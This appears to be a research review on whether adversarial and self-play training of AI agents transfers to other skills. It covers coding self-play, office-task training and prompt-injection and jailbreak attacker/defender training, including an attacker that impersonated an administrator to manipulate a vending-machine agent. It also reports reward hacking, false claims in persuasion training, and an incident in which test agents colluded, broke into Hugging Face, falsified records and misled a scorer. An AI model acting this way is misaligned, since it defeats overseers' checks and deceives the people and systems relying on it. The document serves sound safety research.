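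Some environments did less damage than others. Training on Sokoban prepared the model better for the laboratory tasks than training on the household tasks did, even though the household tasks look much more like the laboratory ones. The best environments gave the agent a lot of information to sort through and required longer plans. This correlation is weak evidence because it comes from only four environments, but the researchers also tested the first factor directly and found that adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw improved transfer. Attacking a network also involves a lot of information and long plans, so it may be good training, with or without a defender.

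Training on a wide range of tasks has given better results. Surge AI, a company that makes training data, trained Qwen3.5-122B on 363 long office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars, web research and similar work. It first trained the model to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, then used reinforcement learning on the same tasks, with a reward for each requirement the model met. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) and *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) both describe this single training run, so their results count as one piece of evidence.

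| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out office tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks using many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench (tool use while helping a customer) | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The gains were largest on the tasks most similar to the training tasks, as Thorndike and Woodworth's theory would predict. Toolathlon even shares some tools with the training set. The 5.8-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro is more interesting because none of the training tasks involved software engineering, although some used a command line.

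Ritchie and colleagues think that four working habits carried over: choosing a sensible next goal, keeping track of relevant information, remembering the original requirements, and checking the result. For example, one task was to move some functions out of a component in a web application. The original model checked only that the new functions were available, while the trained model also searched for code that still called the old ones and updated it.

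The researchers developed these four categories while reading 103 tasks that the original model had failed and the trained model had passed, so the examples illustrate the explanation better than they test it. Stronger evidence comes from measurements across all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks:

| Behaviour | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts in which the model ran a formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
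| Repeated material in what the model looked up | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Average lines of code added | 415.5 | 111.7 |

These figures show a real change in behaviour but don't identify its cause. The model may have picked up the habit of testing from Kimi's demonstrations. During reinforcement learning, poor attempts could also receive a reward of up to 0.40 for using tools and finishing normally, which may have taught the model to keep trying. There was no comparison model with equal training on other tasks.

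The original model's score on SWE-Bench Pro also looks low. Liang and colleagues measured about 26 percent for Qwen3.5-9B, a far smaller model from the same family, and the larger model only matched that score after training. The two teams used different test settings, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, the larger model may have been struggling to complete tasks in its harness, in which case office training partly helped it use skills it already had. Extra training on the same 363 tasks made performance worse, and Mehta and colleagues suggest that more varied tasks would help more than repeating the same ones.

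The coding study described earlier, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, was also by Surge AI. It trained Kimi K2.7 Code without a teacher or an opponent. The model's reward was the share of requested features that worked, but on tasks that changed an existing program, the reward dropped to zero if the model broke anything that had worked before. Attack-defence CTFs penalise broken services for much the same reason.

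| Benchmark | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE (new features in existing programs) | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 (a revision of version 3) | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon (complete systems built over hours) | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The skills transferred to fairly similar tasks, since most of these tests also involve programming. SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, so the model's 20-point gain there represents four more successes. But its scores rose on both benchmarks that used harnesses it had never trained with, so it had learned more than how to operate one set of tools.

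The original model's failures help explain why a fairly short period of training had such a large effect. On DeepSWE, its typical failed attempt passed 86 percent of the tests for the requested feature. A model this close to success can gain a lot by checking its work against every requirement. After training, the model was also more efficient, taking a median of 98 steps per DeepSWE attempt, down from 150.

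### Learning to predict an environment

An agent can plan better if it knows what its actions are likely to do. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes models trained to predict how an environment will respond, such as what a terminal will print after a command. In one experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning on terminal data alone and tested predictions in three other environments as well:

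| Environment | Prediction score before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal | 32.8 | 47.0 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| Calls to other software tools | 53.5 | 58.5 |

These scores measure how closely the model's predictions match real responses, not whether it became better at repairing software or searching the web. The Qwen team takes the results as evidence that the model learned general facts about how environments behave. However, the improvements in the other environments appeared within the first ten training steps, and one of the graders' five criteria was format. The model may have learned early how to format its predictions, much as Muzsai and colleagues' code-breaking model learned its answer format first.

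In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model to predict responses without using tools, then tested it on agent tasks. Its score rose from 33.3 to 39.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 42.2 to 47.4 percent on a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro. It also gained 9.0 points on BFCL-V4, although its prediction training did not include function calling. In one task, the trained model correctly predicted that a mail server would reject a message before reaching the setting the model had planned to change, so the model changed a different one. These results support the idea that better prediction helps planning, but the researchers did not compare the model with one given the same amount of some other reinforcement learning.

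### Does an opponent add anything?

Most of these studies used SWE-Bench Pro, which allows a rough comparison:

| Training | Opponent | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Bug-planter | 7.8 |
| Liang and colleagues' version of it | Bug-planter | 1.4 |
| SWE-growth | Bug-planter, with a teacher | 4.0 |
| Office tasks | None | 5.8 |
| Coding tasks | None | 4.7 |
| Predicting environments | None | 5.2 |

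The models, test settings and amounts of training differ too much to rank the results. But an opponent is not necessary for this kind of improvement, because the gains without one fall well within the range of gains with one. Two of the gains without an opponent came from training that did not involve repairing software.

It is harder to tell whether an opponent would add anything to training on varied tasks. GameSmith compared its games with an equal amount of non-game material, but nobody has compared bug-planting with an equal amount of varied office or coding work in the same agent. The best evidence for bug-planting comes from Wei and colleagues, who found that self-play beat training on human-written issues. But making the planter compete to plant difficult bugs made little difference, so the advantage probably came from the supply of bugs and the practice at creating them.

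Written instructions can also create at least some of the setbacks that a defender would, without a learning opponent. In another of the Qwen team's experiments, an agent practised in a simulated environment that followed instructions to return errors, withhold results or complete only part of a request. Its score on MCPMark, a test of multi-step tool use, rose from 21.5 to 33.8 percent, compared with 24.6 percent after ordinary simulation. The instructions also gave the simulator more information about the environment, so the obstacles may not account for all of the improvement.

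A bug-planter takes much less human work to train. Experts wrote all 1,700 of Surge AI's coding tasks, while Self-play SWE-RL needed only existing programs and a lot of computing power (512 Nvidia H100 processors for a standard run). The bug-planter's skills may be narrower, though. Wei and colleagues tested their model only on software issues. Among these studies, the tests least like a bug-planting model's training were Liang and colleagues' command-line tasks.

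## Training attackers and defenders on prompt injection and jailbreaks

Self-play SWE-RL worked almost as well when the bug-planter was not rewarded for making repairs difficult. In training against prompt injection and jailbreaks, the attacker's reward depends mainly on beating the defender, so these contests are a better test of the effect of competition. They have made models better at attacking and resisting other models, including some they had not trained against, but there is little evidence that they improve anything else. The study that measured general abilities most closely found that knowledge stayed level and instruction-following got worse.

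### The two kinds of attack

A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. In a direct injection, a user tries to override the app developer's rules. In an indirect injection, the instructions are in something an agent reads while working, such as a web page, a calendar entry or a file. For example, an agent comparing hotel prices might open a page with a hidden instruction to send the user's card details elsewhere. The user is then the victim and may never see the attack.

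A jailbreak is text that gets a model to provide help its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The user is the attacker, and common methods include rewording the request or presenting it as part of a story. Developers test for weaknesses to both prompt injection and jailbreaks by attacking their own models, which they call red-teaming.

Prompt injection and jailbreak attackers both have to work out how another model will interpret a piece of text. If Thorndike and Woodworth were right that skills transfer between tasks through the elements they share, this practice should help most with testing or influencing other models, and much less with mathematics.

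### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both sides. A round has four steps:

1. The attacker receives a plain request, which is harmful half the time.
2. It rewrites the request so that a harmful one looks innocent or a harmless one looks suspicious, while keeping the underlying intent.
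3. The defender answers without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
4. A separate model judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.

The defender earns reward for harmless answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, so it loses points if it refuses everything. The attacker earns reward when the defender gets any of these wrong. The main version also trains the model to imitate its own earlier answers to ordinary requests, so it stays good at conversation.

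Liu and colleagues analyze a simplified version of this contest, in which the attacker's prompt a and the defender's answer d receive a score r(a, d) between −1 and +1. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. A harmful answer scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and no safe answer scores less than 0. They prove that if the contest reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, then r(a, d) ≥ 0 for every possible prompt, so every answer is safe.

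To prove this, suppose the equilibrium defender gives a harmful answer to some prompt. An attacker that always sends this prompt brings the average score down to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the equilibrium score is also −1. But the defender could score 0 by refusing everything, and at an equilibrium neither player can gain by switching strategies.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, and "safe" means only that the scoring model rates the answer as safe. The proof also assumes the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt. Language models choose their words partly at random, so for them the proof shows only that the average score on each prompt is not negative, and they could still occasionally give a harmful answer.

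A defender may also be safe only because it refuses every request, which makes it useless. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that refusing everything is an equilibrium strategy in a game that scores only harm, because no attacker can make such a defender cause harm and no other defender can score higher. Self-RedTeam avoids this by including harmless requests and penalising the defender for refusing them. Neither result gives any reason to expect this training to improve reasoning or planning.

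### What Self-RedTeam changed

The models became safer but remained far from secure. On disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection, the share of harmful answers fell from 86 to 49 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 68 to 21 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. This is near transfer, because the plain requests used in training came from the same collection. Against PAIR, an automated attacker that keeps revising its prompt, the Qwen model's failure rate fell from 31 to 19 percent. Against an attacker that spread its request over several turns of conversation, the rate fell only from 88 to 80 percent.

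Liu and colleagues also trained a defender on fixed prompts with no attacker, which helps isolate the effect of competition. Without the extra conversation examples, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was safer after self-play on all nine measures of how it handled harmful requests. With the examples, it did better than the defender-only version on three, worse on five and the same on one. The 14-billion-parameter model did better on seven of the nine. Self-play also produced about 50 percent more training samples, so some of its advantage may come from extra training.

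The table shows scores for general abilities, in percent, before and after the main version of the training. The last column is the share of answers that a judge model preferred to GPT-4o's, after correcting for length.

| Model | Following instructions (IFEval) | Broad knowledge (MMLU) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.4 → 54.9 | 65.5 → 65.3 | 32.4 → 31.8 | 21.1 → 21.2 |
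| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3 → 68.4 | 71.7 → 71.9 | 33.0 → 32.7 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.4 → 74.3 | 78.9 → 78.9 | 35.9 → 36.2 | 36.9 → 38.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3 → 69.3 | 68.0 → 67.6 | 31.5 → 28.6 | 24.7 → 21.4 |

Knowledge scores hardly changed. The largest drop in science was for the Llama model, which lost about 13 questions out of 448. Every model's score for following instructions fell by 6 to 8.5 points.

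Requiring the model to write out its reasoning in a set format seems to have caused more of that loss than competition did. Without the conversation examples, the 14-billion-parameter model's instruction-following score fell from 80.4 to 69.1 after self-play and to 68.5 after training with no attacker. A self-play version without the format requirement scored 79.9.

The small gains in conversation are also weak evidence that competition helps. Self-play alone cut the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 33.4 to 20.7, and adding the conversation examples raised it to 34.9. A model trained on the same examples without an attacker reached 35.6. But the larger Qwen model scored higher with self-play than without it, 38.1 to 35.5.

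These tests would miss some kinds of transfer. Several are multiple-choice quizzes, the models took them in their default chat format instead of the reasoning format they had practised, and none involves a long task with tools. Still, the results contrast with those for an earlier attacker-defender word game, reported in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024).

### Separate weights for attack and defence

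In Self-RedTeam, one set of weights learns both to attack and to defend, so an update that improves one skill may damage the other. La Malfa and colleagues instead froze the underlying model and trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights that can be attached or removed), one to attack and one to defend. Because the adapters were separate, practice at attacking could help the defender only by giving it better attacks to learn from.

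La Malfa and colleagues' contest uses mosaic attacks, which split a harmful request into several questions that each look harmless. An honest user might also ask the final question, so the defender can't judge it in isolation. They prove that remembering any fixed number of recent messages is not enough in general, because the revealing question may have come before them. The defender needs a running record of whatever affects safety. If m fragments matter, an exact record may have to distinguish 2^m combinations of fragments that have appeared, but storing the combination takes only m bits.

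The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded. The first test used requests held out from the training collection, and the other two used requests from other collections.

| Model and test | Neither side trained | Trained attacker | Trained defender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6, held-out requests | 17.0 | 29.0 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.6, AdvBench | 22.4 | 26.4 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3.6, WildJailbreak | 15.4 | 17.8 | 7.3 |
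| Gemma 4, held-out requests | 63.0 | 74.3 | 48.5 |
| Gemma 4, AdvBench | 69.9 | 80.3 | 52.5 |
| Gemma 4, WildJailbreak | 42.1 | 50.8 | 36.2 |

The defenders' skills transferred to the outside collections better than the Qwen attacker's. That attacker gained 12.0 points on held-out requests but only 4.0 and 2.4 on the outside ones, where just one of six significance tests favoured it. Many WildJailbreak requests don't split into harmless pieces, which limits how well any mosaic attacker can do. A third model, from DeepSeek, changed in the same directions, but mostly by too little to rule out chance.

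Some of the defenders' improvement came from being more cautious in general. On WildJailbreak, refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.4 to 6.7 percent for Qwen and from 0.1 to 10.6 percent for Gemma. The gains were also uneven. On AdvBench, the Qwen defender answered 18 percent of harmful questions about drugs, up from 6 percent.

With separate adapters for attacking and defending, researchers could attach one at a time and test the model on mathematics or coding to see which role improves other skills more. La Malfa and colleagues' experiments covered only harmful and harmless requests.

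### How GPT-Red trains

OpenAI trained GPT-Red on a much larger scale than Self-RedTeam, for which a run took two to four hours on four processors. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models. Few other organisations can match that scale.

Most of the training environments are ordinary agent tasks, such as researching a topic online, handling email or editing a program, with an opening for an attacker. One round goes as follows:

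1. The system picks a task and a defender to carry it out.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the result of one tool call, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender leak private data.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises it. It can also write programs that test many versions at once.
4. Automatic checks reject a final attack that breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real adversary couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
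5. The system inserts the final attack into the defender's work, and the defender continues from there.
6. Graders decide whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the defender finished its original task.
7. The training algorithm updates both models.

The attacker earns reward for a valid attack that works. The defender earns reward only if it resists the attack and finishes the task, so it can't earn reward by refusing to do anything. The rewards are often asymmetric, and the contest isn't strictly zero-sum, because neither side earns reward when the defender resists the attack but fails the task.

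In jailbreak training, a grader scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it. Filters reject attacks that already contain the forbidden information and only ask the defender to translate or reformat it, because the attacker would learn nothing new from the answer.

GPT-Red faced many defenders, including OpenAI's most robust earlier models up to GPT-5.5. Early in training, its attacks were crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. Later attacks imitated the defender's private reasoning, and some models treated the imitation as their own thoughts. In a smaller experiment, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to block a method and recovered once the attacker found another, roughly as autocurriculum theory predicts. Later versions of the attacker also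 did better against nearly all versions of the defender, old and new, so the attacker seemed to be improving overall rather than cycling through the same strategies.

### Success against unfamiliar targets

GPT-Red's attack skills transferred well within red-teaming. Wallace and colleagues recreated an outside contest in which people had tried to attack AI agents through indirect prompt injections. The contest's goals and settings were not in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI's post announcing the model, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the model succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for the human red-teamers.

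Training explains only part of that gap. GPT-5.5, GPT-Red's starting model, roughly matched the human contestants when it couldn't test its attacks. It did much better when it could try them on the defender first, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red also succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 in a related test where both had the same number of tries on the defender, so training had taught it more than to keep trying.

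A second comparison also gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same harness. Each model attempted ten data-theft scenarios against a coding agent, three times per scenario. GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy scenarios but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red solved harder ones. This is stronger evidence of a trained skill than the comparison with people, although ten scenarios is a small test.

GPT-Red also attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Its goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to get the agent to order something worth over $100 and sell it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three by inventing details that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. The real system was new to it but closely resembled the simulation.

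The defenders' skills transferred too. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 partly on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each kind of task and all of agentic coding. By the end of training, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50 to 89 percent of attacks, depending on the test. Some of the remaining failures came from errors in the tests. When OpenAI reran the attacks that people had written for the outside contest, none succeeded.

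GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 percent of attacks that imitate its private reasoning, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 percent, but comparisons between generations are harder to interpret because the models differ in many other ways. A controlled experiment on a smaller GPT-5 model provides better evidence that a learning opponent helps. Wallace and colleagues trained copies of the model against fixed attackers, some of which could test their attacks, and against an attacker that was also learning. Training against the learning attacker produced the fastest improvement and the best final results on held-out direct injections.

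### Why attackers become narrow

In OpenAI's early runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a few strategies. Attackers trained against a defender that didn't learn became good at beating it but did worse against new ones. Self-RedTeam's attacker used a single tactic in 86 percent of its attacks when its defender stayed fixed, but no tactic made up more than 30 percent when the defender was also learning.

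*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) examines why attacks become less varied during training. A Qwen attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 requests per round and received a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The training algorithm compared each attack with the other 15 for the same request. If four of the 16 work, each success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, however original the attack is. From the first round, successful attacks were less varied than the full set, so training kept favouring a narrower range. Attacks that resembled earlier successes also succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures.

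After 12 rounds, the attacks had kept 89 percent of their original variety when the defender was learning, compared with 50 percent when the defender was fixed. Tava ran each condition only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

An attacker that relies on a few kinds of attack also limits what a defender can learn. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) recommends using the version of the defender from when the attacker stops improving, because further training may only fit the defender to the few attacks it sees most often. OpenAI addressed this problem by training the attacker against many models with different strengths, the same approach that helped the simulated wrestlers.

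With nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one model often failed on the others. This could mean that GPT-Red had collected a separate trick for each opponent, which Balduzzi and colleagues warned can happen with pools. Wallace and colleagues think it had learned to probe each model for its particular weakness, a skill that could transfer even if the individual attacks did not. Their explanation fits GPT-Red's success against the vending machine, since an attacker with only a memorised list of tricks would have had more trouble with a new system.

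### Preserving general ability and improving it

Wallace and colleagues don't report any gain in GPT-Red's abilities outside red-teaming, in either the main text or the appendices. They had little reason to look for one, since OpenAI built the model to find weaknesses and doesn't deploy it. The lack of a reported gain is therefore weaker evidence against far transfer than Self-RedTeam's test results.

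GPT-Red's general ability is also hard to credit to competition. It started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, so it could already plan, write code and use tools. OpenAI also mixed ordinary training tasks into the red-team training to keep the model good at following instructions, working on code interactively and being honest. If GPT-Red were better than GPT-5.5 at software repair, those tasks could be the reason rather than competition.

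OpenAI's post says that the normal capabilities of GPT-5.6, the defender, "remain unaffected". This claim is useful to OpenAI because a model can look robust simply by refusing to do things, but the post doesn't claim that resisting attacks made GPT-5.6 better at anything else. GPT-5.6 also trained on a wide range of ordinary tasks.

A score can also stay the same because a gain and a loss cancel out. The 7-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam model ended up slightly better at conversation than it began, but only because the added examples more than offset a loss of about 13 points. GPT-Red's ordinary tasks may have offset a similar loss, or there may have been no loss.

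Attack training might still teach useful habits, because GPT-Red writes scripts to try many versions of an idea, narrows down a secret number by repeatedly dividing the possibilities, and revises its plan after each response. Programmers debug in much the same way. But GPT-5.5 may already have had these skills, in which case red-teaming would only have led it to use them.

To test whether red-team training improves a model's other work, OpenAI could train a copy of GPT-5.5 on the same ordinary tasks as GPT-Red, with the same total amount of training, but replace the red-team contests with other agent work. It could then compare the two models on software repair and long office tasks, without the tool for querying a defender. If GPT-Red did better, that would be the first good evidence that red-team training helps with other tasks.

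## Whether competition teaches deception that spreads

GPT-Red tricked the vending-machine agent by inventing details that made its message seem to come from an administrator. Contests that reward such deception could lead agents to deceive within the contest, to deceive more skillfully in contests they have never played, or to deceive in ordinary work without being asked.

Agents learn to deceive when a game rewards it, but there is little evidence that this makes them better at deceiving in new games. In some experiments, misconduct has spread from one kind of task to others, but it arose from faulty scoring rather than from competing against an opponent that was also learning.

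A false statement is deceptive only if the model has information that contradicts it and uses it to mislead someone. Small models often get facts wrong by accident, so counting false statements can overstate how much they deceive. It also matters whether a test measures ability or willingness to deceive, since a model that lies well when the rules call for it may still report honestly on its own work.

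### Deception within a game

In some games, deception is simply correct play. Kuhn poker, one of SPIRAL's training games, is an example. Suppose the first player holds the queen and checks, and the second player bets. The second player always bets with the king and bets with the jack with probability b. The two cards are equally likely, so the bet is a bluff with probability b/(1 + b). Folding costs the first player one chip. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, so on average it earns

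2(b − 1)/(1 + b)

This equals −1, the result of folding, when b is 1/3. If the second player bluffs less often than that, the first player does better by always folding the queen, and the second player then wins less with the king than they could. Some bluffing is therefore worthwhile against an opponent that learns. But a bluff in poker is only a bet, and all the players know that bets can mislead.

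Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied verbal deception in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to play a version of the video game Among Us. Four crewmates try to finish tasks while one impostor tries to kill them, and the crewmates don't know who the impostor is. When a player reports a body, the survivors each speak twice, then vote on whom to eject.

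Winning or losing the whole game taught the model little about what to say, so the researchers also rewarded individual messages. Before and after each message, the system asked every living crewmate who the impostor was. If B is the sum of the probabilities they gave to the right answer, the reward for a crewmate's message was

r = B after the message − B before it

Suppose three crewmates each think there is a 30 percent chance that the real impostor is the impostor, and another crewmate's message raises this to 50 percent. B, the sum of their probabilities, rises from 0.9 to 1.5, so the speaker earns 0.6. Impostors earned more when their messages lowered B.

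Impostors learned to shift blame by accusing someone else, and crewmates who had not seen the murder sometimes believed them. Untrained impostors did this too, though less often, probably by copying the accusations of earlier speakers. Training seems to have strengthened a tactic the model could already use. The crewmates' win rate still settled between 51 and 56 percent, even against impostors trained to beat them.

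More surprisingly, the crewmates also made up evidence. The reward helps explain this, because crewmates were rewarded for leading others to the real impostor, whether or not their statements were true. An invented sighting of the impostor leaving the scene earned as much as a real one if it was equally convincing.

Some of these invented claims may have been mistakes. In one sample game, a crewmate accuses the impostor of killing a player who is alive and in the discussion, which looks more like confusion than a lie. The untrained model also made things up, and Sarkar and colleagues don't report how often either version did. They say the unsupported claims might come from the model's small size. They tested the crewmates with other room layouts and team sizes, but those tests measured wins, and none took place outside the game.

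### A new game about lying

SPIRAL tests whether skill at deception carries over to a new game. In Truth and Deception, one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions and then must guess the true one. SPIRAL's models had never played it. The table shows how often the models beat a fixed Gemini model at this game and, for comparison, at a simple dice game.

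| Model | Truth and Deception | Pig Dice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 49.6% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | 75.5% | 97.6% |
| Trained on noughts and crosses | 79.9% | 97.6% |
| Trained on Kuhn poker | 81.6% | 98.8% |
| Trained on Simple Negotiation | 82.8% | 98.6% |
| Trained on all three games | 84.0% | 99.8% |

The instruction-tuned model scored 75.5 percent without training on any of these games, so ordinary post-training can produce 25.9 points of the 34.4-point rise from 49.6 to 84.0 percent. A player in Pig Dice only has to decide when to stop rolling, yet the base model almost never won, so it was probably failing to make valid moves. Much of its improvement at Truth and Deception could likewise come from learning to follow a game's instructions rather than to deceive.

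Training on noughts and crosses alone raised the score to 79.9 percent. Both players can see the whole board, so the game gives no practice at bluffing. Adding the two games with hidden information raised the score by another 4.1 points, which is the most that practice at bluffing or bargaining could have contributed. When the three specialists played each other at Truth and Deception, the negotiation model won 55.8 percent of its games and the poker model won 45.4 percent, so practice at bluffing with cards gave no visible advantage.

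Liu and colleagues combine the results for the two roles, so it is also unclear whether the models became better at lying or at catching lies. If a model played each role half the time, it could reach 84 percent by winning 68 percent of its games as the liar and all of its games as the questioner. Separate scores would help, because getting better at lying is much more worrying than getting better at catching lies.

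### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Hidden-role games allow lying, but the competing models in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) were instructed to stay truthful. El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The model then learned to imitate the more popular version. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

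The table shows results for text feedback on 1,024 new items per task. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original, minus 50 percentage points. GPT-4o judged whether each text contained false claims, and human evaluators checked the accuracy of its judgments.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | False claims before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
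| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. In one of them, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. But most of the increases are small. If each text counts as an independent sample, only Qwen's rise on social media is clearly larger than chance would produce. The reported increase of 188.6 percent is correct but amounts to about three more false posts per hundred.

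The abstract also makes the trade-off look simpler than it was by pairing a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, figures that come from two Llama models trained in different ways. In the model with the 6.3-point sales gain, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7 percent.

Llama's success did not come mainly from false claims. Its social media posts became more popular while false claims in them became less common. In a separate test, people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches 56.2 percent of the time, and only 2.6 percent of its pitches contained false claims. Even if every pitch with a false claim won because of it, this would explain only about 1.3 of the 6.2 points above an even split.

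The study shows that rewarding a model for popularity can make it less truthful, even when it is instructed to be truthful. It provides less evidence about competition against opponents that learn, because each text competed only with another draft by the same model. Training a copy on randomly chosen drafts would show how much of the change came from the audience's preferences rather than from further training of any kind. The tests also used the same three tasks as the training, so they can't show whether a model that learned to exaggerate in sales pitches would also exaggerate when reporting on its own work.

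### When cheating spreads

Studies of reward hacking test more directly for this kind of spread. A model hacks its reward when it exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. For example, a programming agent might change the tests so that its faulty code passes. If this earns reward, training makes it more likely, and the model may also learn something broader, such as a readiness to cheat or to ignore what people want. Researchers call the spread of bad behaviour beyond the training task emergent misalignment.

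*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that scores for misaligned behaviour rose clearly at about the time models learned to hack their rewards. There was no such rise in training runs where the model never learned to hack, which makes training in general a less likely cause. However, the runs where models learned to hack may also have differed in other ways.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions present hacking as acceptable. This reduced misalignment nearly to the level of models that had never hacked, plausibly because taking a permitted shortcut is not disobedient, so rewarding it does not teach the model to disobey. The second was to train the model on synthetic documents to make it believe that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this belief, even when challenged in a debate, but the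 belief did not prevent the misalignment.

The problem may remain even if a model scores low after such a remedy. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide bad behaviour until something in the context triggers it. Tests should therefore include both ordinary questions and prompts that resemble the original training.

None of this requires an opponent, but a contest can still encourage reward hacking if its scoring has flaws, because the players search for anything that wins. Self-play SWE-RL restores the original tests before scoring a repair, and GPT-Red's training rejects attacks that break the rules, so both block some easy ways to cheat. The success of inoculation prompting suggests that lying in a game whose rules allow it may spread less than cheating that the rules forbid, though the game-training studies above did not test this.

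### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, asked each agent to exploit a particular software flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

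Impossible tasks seem to have caused much of the cheating. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Many agents concluded that their task could not be done properly and looked for another way to get a passing score. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

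The agents also tried to mislead the scorer. They had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they got those answers, so they tried to make their cheating look legitimate. About 7 percent of the transcripts that METR examined contained records that agents had falsified. As far as the investigators could tell, this happened only in small trials.

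This was deliberate deception, since the agents discussed their aims openly in their written reasoning. But they were almost always deceiving a program. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes in a summary with the same title that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In one of the most serious cases, an agent submitted a harmful change to a program's code with a misleading description.

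The investigators may have missed other cases. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to analyse most of it. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. Its first account of the misleading code change did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive.

### Tracing the behaviour to its cause

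The incident alone isn't enough to tell whether training AI agents to attack caused the behaviour, because a model's weights are fixed by the time it is evaluated and reflect everything it has learned. Showing that competition was responsible would require putting a matched model, trained without the contests, in the same situation.

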